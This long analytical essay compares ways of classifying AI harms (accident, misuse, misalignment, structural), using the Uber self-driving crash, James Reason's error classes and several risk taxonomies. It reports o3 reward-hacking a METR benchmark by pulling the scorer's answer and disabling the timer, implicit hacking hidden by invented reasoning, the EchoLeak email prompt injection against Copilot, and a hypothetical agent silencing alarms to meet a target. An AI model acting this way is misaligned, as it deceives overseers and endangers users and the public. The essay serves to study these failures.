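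The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

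With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that she was in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. When that second ended, the system could not avoid her within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

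The NTSB's evidence supports at least three separate causes:

- The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the time that the car was moving looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds in which to start reacting and prevent the crash.
- Uber had weakened the car's emergency braking. Besides programming the one-second delay, it had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted system during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.
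- Uber's safety practices were poor. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It rarely checked the video of its operators, although the checks it did make had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's practices, Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, called these conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB accepts that people monitor automation badly. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also seemed to see the company as the main cause. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he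 called the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's safety culture.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as an example nine months before the final report. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

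The NTSB confirmed part of this. Uber did suppress braking to avoid false alarms, and a car that brakes for no reason does look bad. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe set aside the early theory that the car's vision was at fault, whereas the NTSB found that the system never recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB also gave a technical reason for switching off the Volvo's own brakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention the operator, and the NTSB did not mention competitors or the chief executive in any of its 19 findings. Uber may still have been under pressure. It told investigators that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars, which one would expect of a company in a hurry. Even so, the evidence for competition as a cause is weaker than for the three causes in the list.

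Accident fits this crash best of the three AI categories. Nobody wanted Herzberg dead, and the system braked as its designers had specified. The NTSB's report has "Accident Report" on its cover, but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the event "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable. Krueger objects to the word for the same reason. The choice of word made little difference in this case, since Landsberg agreed with his colleagues about the causes.

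The criminal law treated the operator and the company differently. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. So the person convicted was the one at the last step of the chain, on whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe think policy concentrates too much.

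The NTSB, which does not assign blame, did the opposite. Although it ranked the operator's inattention first, it addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organizations building AI can drift towards disaster through ordinary organizational dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process. Some of this fits Uber. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Landsberg thought the company dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well. But Uber had few safety processes to complete, and anyone whose job was to notice the drift may still have been negligent.

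### A fourth class, or a way of looking at the other three?

Some writers treat structural risk as another category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side, and Google DeepMind's plan makes structural risks its fourth area. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are partly responsible for the ambiguity about whether structural risk is a category, because they wrote of a structural "perspective" that should complement the misuse and accident perspectives but introduced it with risks that fit neither.

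Clarke and Whittlestone treat structural risk as a perspective rather than a category. Looking at a risk structurally, they say, means asking how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. One can ask this about any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. A better question is how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how far changing people's incentives would reduce it. If they are right, Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural needs rewording, though he could still say that incentives matter a great deal to most of it.

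Clarke and Whittlestone do describe two groups of risks that the perspective brings out: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that aren't really about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear instability. Their examples of the first group include the Uber crash, for which they repeat Zwetsloot and Dafoe's explanation and mistakenly call the victim a passenger. Both groups overlap with misuse and accident, but each also includes cases that belong to neither. For example, competent people with no ill intent might gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this case only with misuse and accident. It does overlap with misalignment, because the systems end up with aims that people would reject. The nuclear case is a clearer example of a risk outside all three categories.

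Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls structural risk a "distinct category" but also writes that "most AI risks have structural underpinnings". He divides structural risks by whether they begin with a social structure such as competition, an AI system, or a feedback loop between the two, though he admits that it can be hard to tell which came first. His examples include someone using AI to design a bioweapon and a company releasing a misaligned model early because of a race. Most writers would file the first under misuse and the second under misalignment.

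The overlap is hard to avoid because the categories rest on different criteria. Misuse, misalignment and accident differ in who, if anyone, wanted the harm. A case is "structural" if changing one actor's behaviour would not have made much difference, so it can also belong to one of the other three categories.

The second question also works better for risks than for events. An attentive operator would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, and the factory brakes would have avoided it in most of Volvo's simulations. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency so that the factory brakes could stay on, and it put a second person back in the car. Uber could therefore have prevented this death by itself, which makes the crash a poor example of structural harm. A better example is the risk, before the crash, that some company's test car would kill someone, if several companies were competing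 and Arizona required little of any of them.

In a later comment under the *Clarifications* post, its author answered an objection to calling the Uber crash an accident. By then he found it rather unnecessary and confusing to sort risks into accident, misuse and structural. He wrote that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could label a case misuse, accident or structural according to which cause it mostly involved, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

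This is a good reason to treat structure as a way of looking at all three categories, though a few risks, like the nuclear one, fit none of the three. If "structural" were a fourth category that excluded the others, an investigator who had classified the Uber crash as an accident would have no reason to ask whether anyone had put the engineers under pressure.

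## How safety science sorts human error, and where the AI categories fit

When the water company's operator turned off the approvals to please her manager, she committed a violation, the standard term in safety research for knowingly breaking a rule, usually without wanting any harm. The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors, violations and sabotage in his 1990 book *Human Error*. Models like his are part of the basic education of many people in safety-critical industries, according to *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*.

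Reason became interested in violations because of the Chernobyl disaster. In a later book chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he finds several kinds of failure in the hours before the reactor exploded. The people who planned that night's experiment made mistakes. An operator let the power fall below the required level, which was a slip. The operators then deliberately broke safety procedures to finish testing a device that was meant to make the plant safer. These violations were hard to call errors, since the operators did what they meant to do, but they didn't want an explosion.

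### Errors, violations and sabotage

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by asking three questions about intention. The last two questions in this list come from his chapter on violations.

1. Did the person intend to act at all? If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip (did the wrong thing) or a lapse (forgot something).
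3. Did the plan achieve its aim? If not, the plan was probably inadequate, which makes it a mistake.
4. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, it was a violation.
5. Did the person break the rule in order to do damage? If so, it was sabotage.

| Class | Everyday example | At the water company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster | The operator means to silence a broken alarm and clicks on the one next to it |
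| Lapse | Leaving the letter you meant to post on the hall table | She turns off the approvals during a repair and forgets to turn them on again |
| Mistake | Taking a shortcut without knowing that the road is closed | She believes the alarms only report sensor faults, so she tells the agent to ignore them |
| Violation | Walking across the grass in a park that asks people to keep to the paths | She knows the approvals must stay on and turns them off to save money |
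| Sabotage | Vandalising a railway line | She turns them off so that the taps will run dry |

These classes are not a partition either, because a violation can also be a mistake, as when someone breaks a good rule, wrongly believing that nothing will go wrong. Reason calls this a "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention. His main example is the Chernobyl operators, who shut down one safety system after another without understanding the physics of the reactor.

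Reason also borrowed three levels of performance from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill level, where slips and lapses occur, people carry out routines with little conscious thought. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar kind of problem and apply a rule they already know. At the knowledge level, they face something new and have to work it out. The levels matter here mainly because they divide mistakes into two kinds. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment makes a knowledge-based one. A card with the right formula might help the physician, but the junior doctor wouldn't know to look for it.

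The classes also differ in who is likely to notice the problem. Reason, in a passage the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips, partly because the ideal plan isn't always obvious. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, looked for this pattern in incident reports from a US aviation database. Most of the reported errors were lapses or mistakes, and in most of those cases an air traffic controller had to step in. Slips were rare. Alexander thinks this is because pilots notice and correct their own slips before they become worth reporting. That is plausible, but the database can't confirm it because it doesn't include the corrected slips.

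### Several codes for one event

A crash usually involves more than one person's errors. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed several disasters to combinations of many causes, each necessary but none sufficient. In his "Swiss cheese" model, these failures are holes in successive slices, from decisions in head office down to the last action before the accident.

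The model did not specify what the holes were. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, tried to fill that gap for aviation. They began with more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined their categories with data from the army, the air force and civilian bodies. The resulting system, usually called HFACS, has four levels:

- Unsafe acts are what the crew did. They divide into errors (of skill, decision or perception) and violations, which are either routine or exceptional.
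- Preconditions are the state the crew was in, such as tired, ill or overconfident, and practices such as poor coordination.
- Unsafe supervision includes inadequate training, pairing two inexperienced pilots for a difficult flight, and leaving a known problem uncorrected.
- Organisational influences include budgets, equipment, working climate and time pressure.

An investigator normally records several codes, often on several levels. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light. Nobody noticed that the altitude hold had disconnected and the plane was slowly descending. Shappell and Wiegmann treat fixation on a warning light as a classic skill-based error, and also use this crash to illustrate poor crew coordination, which is a precondition. The two codes suggest different remedies. Better cockpit warnings might have broken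 the crew's fixation. A rule that one pilot always flies the plane would have helped even if the others had stayed fixated.

The Uber crash would probably get codes on all four levels. The operator broke the phone policy, which was a violation. Her many earlier trips on the same route could well have made her complacent, which is a precondition. Uber rarely checked the videos of its operators, which was a failure of supervision, and it had no safety division, which is an organisational matter. Because Uber had caught other operators doing the same, the violation may have been routine, meaning habitual and tolerated. Shappell and Wiegmann say that an investigator who finds a routine violation must look further up the chain of command for the people who failed to enforce the rule, which in this case would mean looking at the operator's managers.

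The one-second delay in braking is harder to place, because the four levels follow a chain of command and the delay was a software design choice. The nearest heading is probably resource management, an organisational category that covers badly designed equipment. The lack of a clear place for design choices is a weakness for AI incidents, where they are often the main thing to investigate.

HFACS still avoids much of the trouble that the AI categories have with mixed cases, because investigators use it to classify acts and conditions rather than whole events. They don't have to decide whether the Everglades crash as a whole was a skill-based error, and two codes can both be true of one crash without contradiction. Wang and colleagues make a related point about AI taxonomies, that errors, harms, risks and failures of function are different units and not interchangeable. People using HFACS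 can disagree about which code fits an act, and researchers have measured how often they do.

### Where accident and misuse fit

Reason uses the word "accident" in a separate list that grades outcomes by severity. The list ranges from what he calls free lessons, unsafe acts that happened to do no harm, to accidents, which kill people or do other serious damage. He warns against inferring one list from the other. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear plant can contribute to a catastrophe. A terrible outcome often follows from an ordinary moment of absent-mindedness, though managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible blunder caused it.

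For Reason, "accident" names an outcome, while "slip", "mistake" and "violation" name acts. In the AI scheme, "accident" also implies that nobody intended the harm, but the category still combines slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. It also includes cases where people did exactly as they were told. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to gather in an area that lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, and the survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to the sea. To prevent a repetition, a safety manager would have had to change the procedure, since training people to follow it would have made things worse.

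Misuse corresponds well to sabotage when someone breaks a system's rules to hurt people. But the AI categories have no separate place for someone who breaks the rules without meaning harm. An operator who turns off approvals to save money has to be grouped with either the saboteurs or the people who broke no rule.

The difference between a violation and sabotage affects what to do about her. Reason reports a test of two explanations for rule-breaking among 182 operators on a North Sea oil platform. The first used four factors, including whether workers saw a better way to do the job and how well planned the work was, and it accounted for 64% of the variation in violations. The second, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for only 20%, and combining the two raised the total to just 67%. The test covered only one workforce, and managers can't necessarily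 change a factor that predicts violations. But the result is some reason to think that the water company would gain more from making approvals quick and easy than from treating its operators as potential attackers.

People can also cause disruption on purpose without breaking a rule. British train crews who "worked to rule" took every break they were due, and by the end of the day trains were scattered all over the country. Reason calls this malicious compliance and distinguishes it from wanting damage. Someone could likewise use an AI system to do damage deliberately while making only requests that its terms of use allow. That would be misuse by the usual definition, but a developer who looked only for broken rules would not detect it.

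Even professionals find it hard to distinguish violation from sabotage. *Violations*, a section of US Coast Guard guidance for marine investigators, cites Reason in defining sabotage as breaking a rule with the explicit purpose of causing damage. Its example of sabotage is a group of ship's engineers who built a pipe to carry oily water past the separator and into the sea, because heavy use of the separator would have raised maintenance costs and cut their bonuses. They knew they were polluting the sea, but that wasn't their purpose, so by the guidance's own definition this looks like a violation. The engineers are much like Grace's Bob, who foresaw a ruined future and bought the system anyway.

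### Whose plan counts?

Misalignment is the hardest of the three categories to place, because its class depends on which plan one takes as the reference. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring code worked out the correct answer in advance, then timed the kernel and compared its output with that answer. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the running scoring code for the answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The result appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

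From the developer's side, this looks like the result of a mistake. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the usual formal account. Let R be the true reward, which measures what the developer really wants, and let R̂ be the proxy reward, which the developer can measure and uses in training. Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high R̂ by exploiting loopholes and does badly on R. The developer's plan was to raise R by training on R̂. Training did raise R̂, so the execution went as planned, but the plan was inadequate. That is Reason's definition of a mistake. (METR points out that o3 received no reward for its score on this test. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that similar cheating had paid off during training.)

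Other developer faults would belong to other classes. An engineer who typed a minus sign in the wrong place in the reward code would have made a slip. A manager who knew about the loophole and released the model anyway, against company rules, would have committed a violation.

From the system's side, o3's behaviour can be read in at least two ways. If the plan was to get a high score, o3's actions went as planned and achieved their aim, so there was no error of any kind. If the standard is what the user asked for, the behaviour looks like a violation. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Nothing suggests that o3 was trying to hurt anyone, so sabotage doesn't fit. The closest human comparison is probably a worker who cuts a corner to meet a target.

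Massaiu (2006) argues in *Human error and models of behaviour* that an action is an error only in comparison with some standard of correct performance, which is why the same behaviour can be classified in several ways. Reason (1990) defines an error as a planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, but leaves open whether the intention is the actor's or someone else's. Whose intention counts often makes little difference with a human operator, because the operator and the company both want to keep the plant intact. It matters a great deal with misalignment, where the actor's aims are in doubt.

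Shah and colleagues in effect use the developer's intentions as the reference plan. They describe misalignment as a property of the AI system, which one can assess by examining the model, but their definition also depends on whether the designers would endorse the system's reasons. Examining the model may reveal those reasons, but only the designers can supply the standard for judging them. This is sensible for a company planning its own safety work, but it treats the developer's mistake as a fault of the system. A flawed reward, for example, counts as a source of misalignment, under the name specification gaming.

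HFACS suggests that an investigator can record both causes, coding the faulty reward high in the organisation and the model's shortcut as an unsafe act. METR's results support doing so. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by getting a higher score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. So loopholes in the scoring weren't enough to produce the cheating, and something about the models mattered too. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR did occasionally see.

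### Three questions about intention

Reason's classes separate three easily confused questions: whether the person intended the act, whether they intended to break a rule, and whether they intended the harm. Someone who didn't intend the act can't have intended to break a rule or cause harm by it, so only five combinations of answers are possible.

| Act intended? | Breach intended? | Harm intended? | Safety science | AI scheme, for a person's act |
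| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | Slip or lapse | Accident |
| Yes | No | No | Mistake, or a correct act with a bad result | Accident |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violation | Accident |
| Yes | No | Yes | Malicious compliance | Misuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Sabotage | Misuse |

The AI scheme classifies people's actions only by the third question, about the harm, which is why so much ends up under accident. It classifies AI systems' actions by something closer to the second question, about the breach, since misalignment depends on what the developers would reject. This is why misalignment and accident overlap when the water company's agent silences the alarms to reach its target. The case is correctly classified as misalignment by the breach and as an accident by the harm.

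It also explains why knowing that nobody wanted a disaster is little help in classifying it. The Chernobyl operators didn't want an explosion, but they bypassed the safety systems deliberately. The crew of the airliner that crashed in the Everglades wanted neither the crash nor the descent that led to it. Calling both disasters accidents leaves out which of these things people chose.

### Do the classes carry over to AI systems?

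One objection is that Reason's scheme is about human minds. He explains slips by habit and limited attention, and lapses by failures of memory. He describes the typical rule-breaker as a young man with a high opinion of his own skill. An AI model has a different history and different weaknesses, so it would be odd if its failures fell into the same classes for the same reasons.

The objection is weakest for the division between planning and execution. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts AI agents' failures into reasoning, control-flow and action failures, based largely on records of what failing agents did. Reasoning failures, such as using the wrong context, resemble mistakes. Action failures, which occur when the agent uses an external tool to carry out a decision, resemble slips. Control-flow failures include repeating a step, which Reason says people do when an interruption makes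 them lose their place. These comparisons require only that one can distinguish what the agent decided from what it then did, not that the agent has a human memory.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow more directly from HFACS and look for three kinds of cause in each incident. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. They use "cognitive error" as an analytic category for suggesting hypotheses, and say it implies no human-like mental state. They also accept that the categories overlap somewhat. A badly specified reward could be a system factor or a contextual one, and they advise recording it wherever that best helps someone find a fix.

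Violation is the hardest class to apply to AI, because it requires the actor to know that it is breaking a rule. Ezell and colleagues face this problem with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be a mistake, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be something like a violation. Public information doesn't show which happened. METR left one of its tasks out of its main results for a similar reason. The task allowed only a few kinds of operation, and the models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it. In Reason's terms, the first would be a violation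 and the second a lapse.

A model's written reasoning may help, but it is not always accurate. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model writes plausible but invented reasoning that hides the exploit. Shah and colleagues also imagine a trading system whose training rewards it for making money and penalises it for getting caught at insider trading. This training might produce a system that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. If asked whether it had knowingly broken a rule, that system would say no, and would in a sense be sincere.

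Another way to look for knowledge of a breach is to test whether a model tracks what a scorer will accept separately from whether its answer does the intended task, as *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) does. In the environment it studies, visible reward hacking appears only in models that have developed this ability to a measurable degree. That makes "violation" a reasonable word for the hacking there, since the model had represented the difference between the two standards. It is less clear whether the result holds for agents in ordinary use, which often have no single scorer to track.

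METR's post also gives an older example of reward hacking, in which an AI system played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. It could not have known that it was cheating, so nobody could sensibly call its behaviour a violation. The label "reward hacking" therefore covers both this system and one that could state what the user wanted.

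Investigators can't observe human intentions directly either. Massaiu notes that they usually infer them from outward evidence and need not rely on the person's own account. With an AI model, they can gather some of that evidence by repeating a task under different instructions, which they couldn't do with the Chernobyl operators. METR added different instructions to another of its tasks and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. If it had merely overlooked what the user wanted, a reminder should have helped. METR acknowledges that o3 may instead have treated the task as a puzzle in which clever tricks were allowed, which would make its error a mistake about the rules. An investigator could test that too by changing the prompt again.

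## Replacing one label with several separate questions

Since one case can meet two definitions, some researchers stop asking which category it belongs to and ask about each possible cause separately. Reason's questions about intention do this for a person's act. For harm involving an AI system, two questions cover most of what the three categories are meant to capture:

- Did any person want the harm?
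- Did the AI system act for reasons its developers would reject?

The word "any" gives the question "Did any person want the harm?" only one true answer, however many people took part, while "Who wanted the harm?" can have several. As long as both yes-or-no questions have a definite answer, every event gets exactly one pair of answers, so the four possible pairs form a partition.

| | Developers would accept the AI's reasons | Developers would reject the AI's reasons |
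| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person wanted the harm** | Misuse | Both (no usual name) |
| **Nobody wanted the harm** | Neither (usually "accident") | Misalignment |

This resolves two of the earlier difficulties. The incident in which the water company's agent silenced the alarms at night to meet its target, which counted as both misalignment and an accident, is now only misalignment. The case of the criminal group that trains its own model to run frauds, which Google DeepMind's definitions leave out, now counts as misuse, because the group wanted the harm and, as the developer, has no objection to the model's reasons.

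Someone still has to decide what "want" means. That decision determines whether Grace's story about Bob belongs under "both" or under misalignment alone. The table is a partition either way, but people who define "want" differently will fill it in differently.

Cases in the "both" class also get the same pair of answers even when they need different remedies. Suppose a saboteur asks the agent to cut off the town's water, and the agent recognises the sabotage but helps because its training rewarded it for pleasing users. The harm needed both of them, so either a better-trained agent or tighter control of access would have prevented it. Now suppose the saboteur closes the main valve herself on the same night that the agent, for its own reasons, shuts down the pumps. Either act alone would have left the town without water, so the company has to fix both problems.

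"Accident" now covers every case where the answer to both questions is no. A part might fail in a way no engineer had seen before, which is bad luck. An operator might never have asked what the alarms were for, which is negligence. Or every utility in the region might supervise its agents too little because its competitors do the same. The company might prevent the first with a spare pump and the second with training, but preventing the third probably requires a regulator.

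### Did anyone foresee it?

We can divide the leftover class further by asking whether someone who could have prevented the harm, other than the person who wanted it, foresaw it. A saboteur always foresees the damage and could prevent it by stopping, so counting her would make the answer "yes" in every case of misuse. "Foresee" here means knowing that the harm might happen, so it includes recklessness.

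With three yes-or-no questions there are eight possible results (2 × 2 × 2).

| Did a person want it? | Would developers reject the AI's reasons? | Did someone else foresee it? | Example at the water company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | A new kind of sensor fault makes real alarms look false, and the agent ignores them |
| No | No | Yes | The agent misreads the alarms as it did last month, because the manager put off the repair |
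| No | Yes | No | The agent silences the alarms to meet its target, which it never did in testing |
| No | Yes | Yes | The developer saw the agent silence alarms in testing and sold it anyway |
| Yes | No | No | The operator stops the pumps by giving the agent a false maintenance order, and nobody suspects her |
| Yes | No | Yes | She gives the same false order, but her manager had read her threats and left her access in place |
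| Yes | Yes | No | She openly asks the agent to cut off the town, and to everyone's surprise it helps in order to please her |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same happens, but the developer knew that the agent would help with sabotage and had told nobody |

The foresight question separates the manager who put off a repair from the one who had no way of knowing. It also identifies people the usual labels leave out. In the sixth row, the harm still counts as misuse, but the record shows that the manager could have acted. This partly addresses Krueger's complaint that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes reckless developers well.

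However, it still does not separate negligence from bad luck. The operator who never asked about the alarms foresaw nothing, so she stays in the first row. To move her, an investigator would have to ask what she ought to have known, which is a judgement about standards rather than a fact about her state of mind. Many structural cases also stay in the first row, because perhaps nobody was "able to prevent" the harm, unless a regulator had the power to.

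The question could also discourage companies from looking for hazards if regulators punished every "yes". A company that writes down the hazards it finds leaves evidence of foresight that wouldn't exist if it had never looked.

### Asking the questions in order

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, also include foresight in their classification, but they ask their questions one at a time. Their decision tree sorts society-scale harms by who is accountable, and each case stops at the first question answered "no".

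| Question about the AI technology's creators | Type of harm if the answer is "no" |
| --- | --- |
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
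| Are they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if "yes", state weaponization) |

Five independent yes-or-no questions would have 32 possible results. The tree has only six because it stops early, and every case still ends up in exactly one of them.

Two of the six types have no counterpart among misuse, misalignment and accident. "Willful indifference" describes people who expect harm and accept it as a side effect of profit or influence. In Critch and Russell's story, automated testing shows that a company gains users when it gets them to cause each other problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps postponing any change to a profitable strategy. "Diffusion of responsibility" covers cases like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over a trillion dollars within minutes.

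When a case stops early in the tree, the answers to later questions go unrecorded. If one of those trading companies had wanted a crash, the case would still stop at the first question, and nobody would ask about intent. The tree also has no question about why the AI system behaves as it does. In another of the stories, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Most writers would call this misalignment, but the tree classifies it as "worse than expected", along with every other well-meant product that does harm.

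People who misuse somebody else's system are also hard to place, because the questions are about the system's creators. Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponization includes delivery-drone software that someone repurposes to carry explosives. But the software's original developers meant no harm, so anyone who counted them as the "creators" would stop at an earlier question.

Critch and Russell consider a classification useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, so covering every case isn't enough. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would put every harm in exactly one category without helping anyone. The tables above should have to meet the same standard.

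### From eight pathways to the MIT codes

The most widely used scheme of separate questions grew out of *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Yampolskiy asked whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment or "independently", through the system changing itself. The two times and four causes give eight pathways. In one, someone with access, even a janitor, sabotages a system during development. In another, a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a deployed system friendly, which Yampolskiy admits is very unlikely.

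The scheme still assigns each danger only one cause, so mixed cases remain a problem. Yampolskiy wrote that most of the dangers could appear in several categories and listed each under the one where it was most likely to occur. A malicious designer can also build in any of the other kinds of fault, so "on purpose" overlaps with the rest. Critch and Russell say the scheme isn't exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. When several AI systems with different objectives are involved, the creators may have no shared intent.

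In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from Yampolskiy's scheme to code 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The repository is a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their coders found "cause" too broad to apply because it seemed to include intent and timing. In the final version, coders answer three questions about each risk: which entity caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it arises. They were able to code 1,480 of the risks.

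| Question | Share of coded risks |
| --- | --- |
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, which is close to the usual idea of misuse. An AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment is second, at 14%. Together these two familiar combinations account for only about a third of the risks. The percentages show how often each combination appears in lists of risks, not how often the harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues did not try to record likelihood or severity.

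The "other" code combines mixed cases with unclear ones. For entity, it covers risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting, as well as risks whose source is ambiguous or missing. For intent, it covers risks that could be either intentional or unintentional, as well as descriptions that don't specify. Slattery and colleagues' first version had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but they merged them because most of the clearly specified risks fitted one of two main answers. This made coding easier, but the published shares no longer show how many of the 30% coded "other" are mixed and how many are just vague.

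The same codes yield "other" far less often when applied to real events. In the AI Incident Database, a program assigned them to 988 incidents. It coded the entity as "other" in only 8 and the intent as "other" in only 12, or about 1% in each case. Part of the difference is probably real, because a news report about a faked video is more specific than a framework entry that reads only "privacy". But real events often leave intent in doubt, so the program may also be assigning the likelier code when a report doesn't settle the question.

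Another problem is that the database's intent code doesn't record who had the intention. The database lists 416 incidents as intentional, but only 289 have a human or "other" as the entity (281 + 8), so at least 127 (416 − 289) must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". Many of these seem likelier to be scams in which a person had the intention and the AI produced the fake than cases in which an AI system meant to do harm. The two questions at the start of this section avoid this confusion because one is about people and the other is about the system.

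Slattery and colleagues also define "intentional" unusually broadly in these codes, as any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wanted it. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of misuse. Bob's ruined future would probably count as intentional because he half expected it, and harm from a product whose maker knew the danger might count too.

Even so, separate codes can show changes that a single label would blur. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the share of reported incidents with an intentional cause and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images grew to around half of those reported. The rise in the intentional share may largely reflect the spread of these systems. Comparing the trends with and without them would test this explanation.

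*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further, with seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** was the harm intentional?
- **Competency:** did the model succeed at something people didn't want, or fail at something they did?
- **Entity:** did the risk come from humans, AI systems or a combination?
- **Polarity:** was one agent involved, or several interacting?
- **Linearity:** did the harm follow a direct path, or come from feedback and cascades?
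- **Reach:** did it stay with those directly involved, or spill over to others?
- **Order:** was it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect?

The paper is useful mainly because it links the answers to remedies. For intentional harm it lists customer checks and stronger model security, and for unintentional harm, accountability mechanisms and analysis of why systems failed. The competency question is especially useful for the leftover class, because it separates systems that were too weak for their job from those that were capable of something nobody wanted.

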